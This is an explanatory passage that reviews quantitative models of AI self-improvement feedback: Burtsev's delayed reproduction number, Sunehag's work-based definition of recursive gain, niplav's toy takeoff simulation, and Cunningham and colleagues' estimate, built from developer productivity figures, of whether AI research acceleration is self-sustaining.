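Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes a fixed delay τ, the time between an improvement in AI and its effect on further research. In this model, the speed of progress is the product of three factors: a baseline rate of research, a factor that falls as improvements become harder to find, and a factor that rises with the capability reached τ earlier. A reproduction number shows whether a small gain grows or fades from one cycle to the next:

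R = share of gains that get through × strength of feedback ÷ rate of hardening

The rate of hardening corresponds to L in the search model, and the other two factors together correspond to c. If half of an improvement's potential benefit is lost in testing and integration, R is halved. Gains grow if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The delay does not affect whether gains grow or fade, but it limits how fast they can grow.

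It also prevents the search model from reaching infinity. With a delay, the search speed depends on the best program found τ earlier:

dN/dt = N(t − τ)^ρ

During any period of length τ, the programs that set the search speed already exist, so the speed and N both stay finite. Once N is large, each period raises it to about the power ρ, which multiplies the best score by ρ. If ρ is 1.5 and the delay τ is six months, the best score grows by about 50% every six months, however many proposals the system makes. Burtsev derives the same limit for a small gain, whose growth rate cannot exceed (ln R)/τ. In this example, the gain takes at least ten months to double, and halving the delay would halve that minimum.

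A larger baseline rate of research speeds up progress without changing R. A laboratory that doubles its staff may advance much faster even if R is far below 1, while a system with R slightly above 1 may show no acceleration for some time. Several laboratories can form a self-amplifying system together. If each of two laboratories has an R of 0.6 from its own improvements and 0.5 from the other's, neither would amplify its gains alone, but their combined R is 1.1.

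Burtsev's main simulations assume a limit to capability under the current approach to AI, and place artificial general intelligence halfway to that limit and superintelligence at 80%. The delay is six months. As capability rises, R first rises because more gains get through, then falls to 0 near the limit.

| Feedback strength | Highest R | Years to artificial general intelligence | Further years to superintelligence |
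|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Crossing the threshold makes no abrupt difference. The second interval shortens by 19 years even when R never exceeds 0.18, and by 60 years when R peaks at 1.06. Burtsev set the 24-year baseline to match surveys of experts and chose the other values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts.

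### Less work or just less time?

A system can find improvements sooner while doing more work for each one, so *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines positive recursive gain by work rather than time. A system has positive recursive gain if it helps build a successor that needs less work for the next comparable improvement, or that achieves a bigger improvement with the same resources. Two improvements are comparable if they are equally large relative to the systems that produced them. The paper calls a system recursively self-improving only if such gains continue over several generations.

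By this definition, the search model can accelerate without any recursive gain. The number of proposals per improvement rises as e^(Lx), even when c is above L and the waits shrink. If the extra speed comes from running more machines, each improvement therefore takes more work than the last. The work per improvement falls along with the waits when the speed comes from programs that need less computing for each proposal.

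The work needed to find improvements of the same size can't keep falling forever. If the first improvement takes 1,000 steps, at most 999 reductions are possible, because each saves at least one step. If each generation cut the work by 10%, it would reach a single step after about 66 generations. A longer sequence needs larger improvements or additional information from outside the system.

Sunehag also counts human and machine work separately, because one can fall while the other rises. Suppose an improvement needs 400 hours of human work, from a laboratory whose staff supply 40 hours a day, and two days of machine work that can be done at the same time. The improvement takes ten days. With the next AI system, the human work falls to 100 hours, or two and a half days, and the machine work triples to six days. The improvement now takes six days instead of ten, and reducing the human work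 further would save no time.

Running agents in parallel also wastes some work. Sunehag cites Toby Ord's analysis of OpenAI's published results on the benchmark SEC-Bench Pro. To reach the same score, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent, and sixteen needed about four times as many. If every agent works at the same rate, four agents finish in about half the time and sixteen in about a quarter, so speed grows roughly with the square root of the number of agents. This result comes from a single benchmark, but it is close to Forethought's median assumption that speed grows as the number of agents to the power 0.6.

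### Jumps from rare finds

Even in the basic model, the search speeds up unevenly because some improvements are much larger than others. With an exponential tail, an improvement multiplies the search speed by at least m with probability m^(−L/c). If c equals L, half of all improvements at least double the speed, and one in ten makes the search at least ten times as fast. If c is half of L, only one in a hundred makes it at least ten times as fast.

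*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by niplav, describes a simulation in which jumps occur for a related reason. Each point on a grid of up to 43 million points represents an algorithm, and the point's value represents that algorithm's intelligence. At every step, the system's resources grow by 0.1%, and the system moves to a neighbouring point if that point is better. It then searches a box around its position and jumps to the best point inside. The box grows with the system's intelligence and resources. A system may stay on one peak for hundreds of steps, until its growing resources expand the box enough to include a higher peak. It then jumps there, and its higher intelligence immediately expands the box further.

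Nine of the 14 runs had at least one jump after the first step, and one jump made the system about 16 times as intelligent. niplav assumes that a better algorithm can search a larger box without taking longer. Each run used a different grid, filled by a method designed to draw realistic mountains, so neighbouring points have similar values. He warns that the space of real algorithms is nothing like this, and later wrote in the comments that he no longer really endorsed the post.

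### Has the feedback passed the threshold?

In experiments with coding agents, testing takes most of the time and a better agent doesn't shorten it much, so any speedup has to come mainly from better proposals. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced about 1.6 times as many usable proposals as the version in which the first agent wrote every change. But if the proposals' scores are independent draws, the chance of a new best score falls from 1 on the first draw to 1/80 on the 80th. If more usable proposals were the only benefit, ρ would be about 0.1.

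Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback for AI development as a whole. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would continue to speed up with no growth in human labour or computing power. In their model this happens when

return to research × research effort gained from AI × capability gained from algorithms > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

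1. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year.
2. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, assuming it has the same effect as doubling the computing power used for training.
3. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore about double research effort, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

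To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey for Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point over the 16 points, below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

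At 9%, the product of the three factors is about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration would need. But if staff and computing power keep growing, feedback of this strength eventually makes algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast as that growth alone would.

The estimate could easily be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and it describes help with human tasks, which are only part of research. But the average would not show a recent increase. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, it would be about 17% per point, slightly above the threshold. The return to research is also uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in inputs, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would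 be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

### What developers report about their own pace

The developers' figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected do not show that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress for any sustained period. They measure parts of the work:

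| Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own productivity | about 4 times |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | about 8 times |
| Share of research decisions on which Claude did better than human researchers | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding models, over six months | 100 times |

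More code does not necessarily mean more progress. Models using a larger share of computing is a sign that they are useful, but it also leaves less for other work. Outside the laboratories, technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

Even if the fourfold estimate is right, the pace of software progress may less than double. With Forethought's median values, four times as many researchers would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they would duplicate some work and share the same computing power. If each researcher worked four times as fast, the pace would double. Doubling it by adding researchers alone would take about ten times as many.

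Forecasters think a large acceleration is possible but unlikely soon. In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines hardware with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, gave it 8%.

Even if the feedback crosses the threshold, it may later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that can improve only some of the algorithms used in training. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power, and AI can speed up only one of them. Progress may accelerate at first, but even if that process came to need no computing power, training would become only twice as efficient. Further progress would then depend on the process that AI cannot improve. The easiest algorithms to improve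 are probably those whose results take few resources to check, so a system could quickly get better at optimising code while barely improving at finding new research directions.
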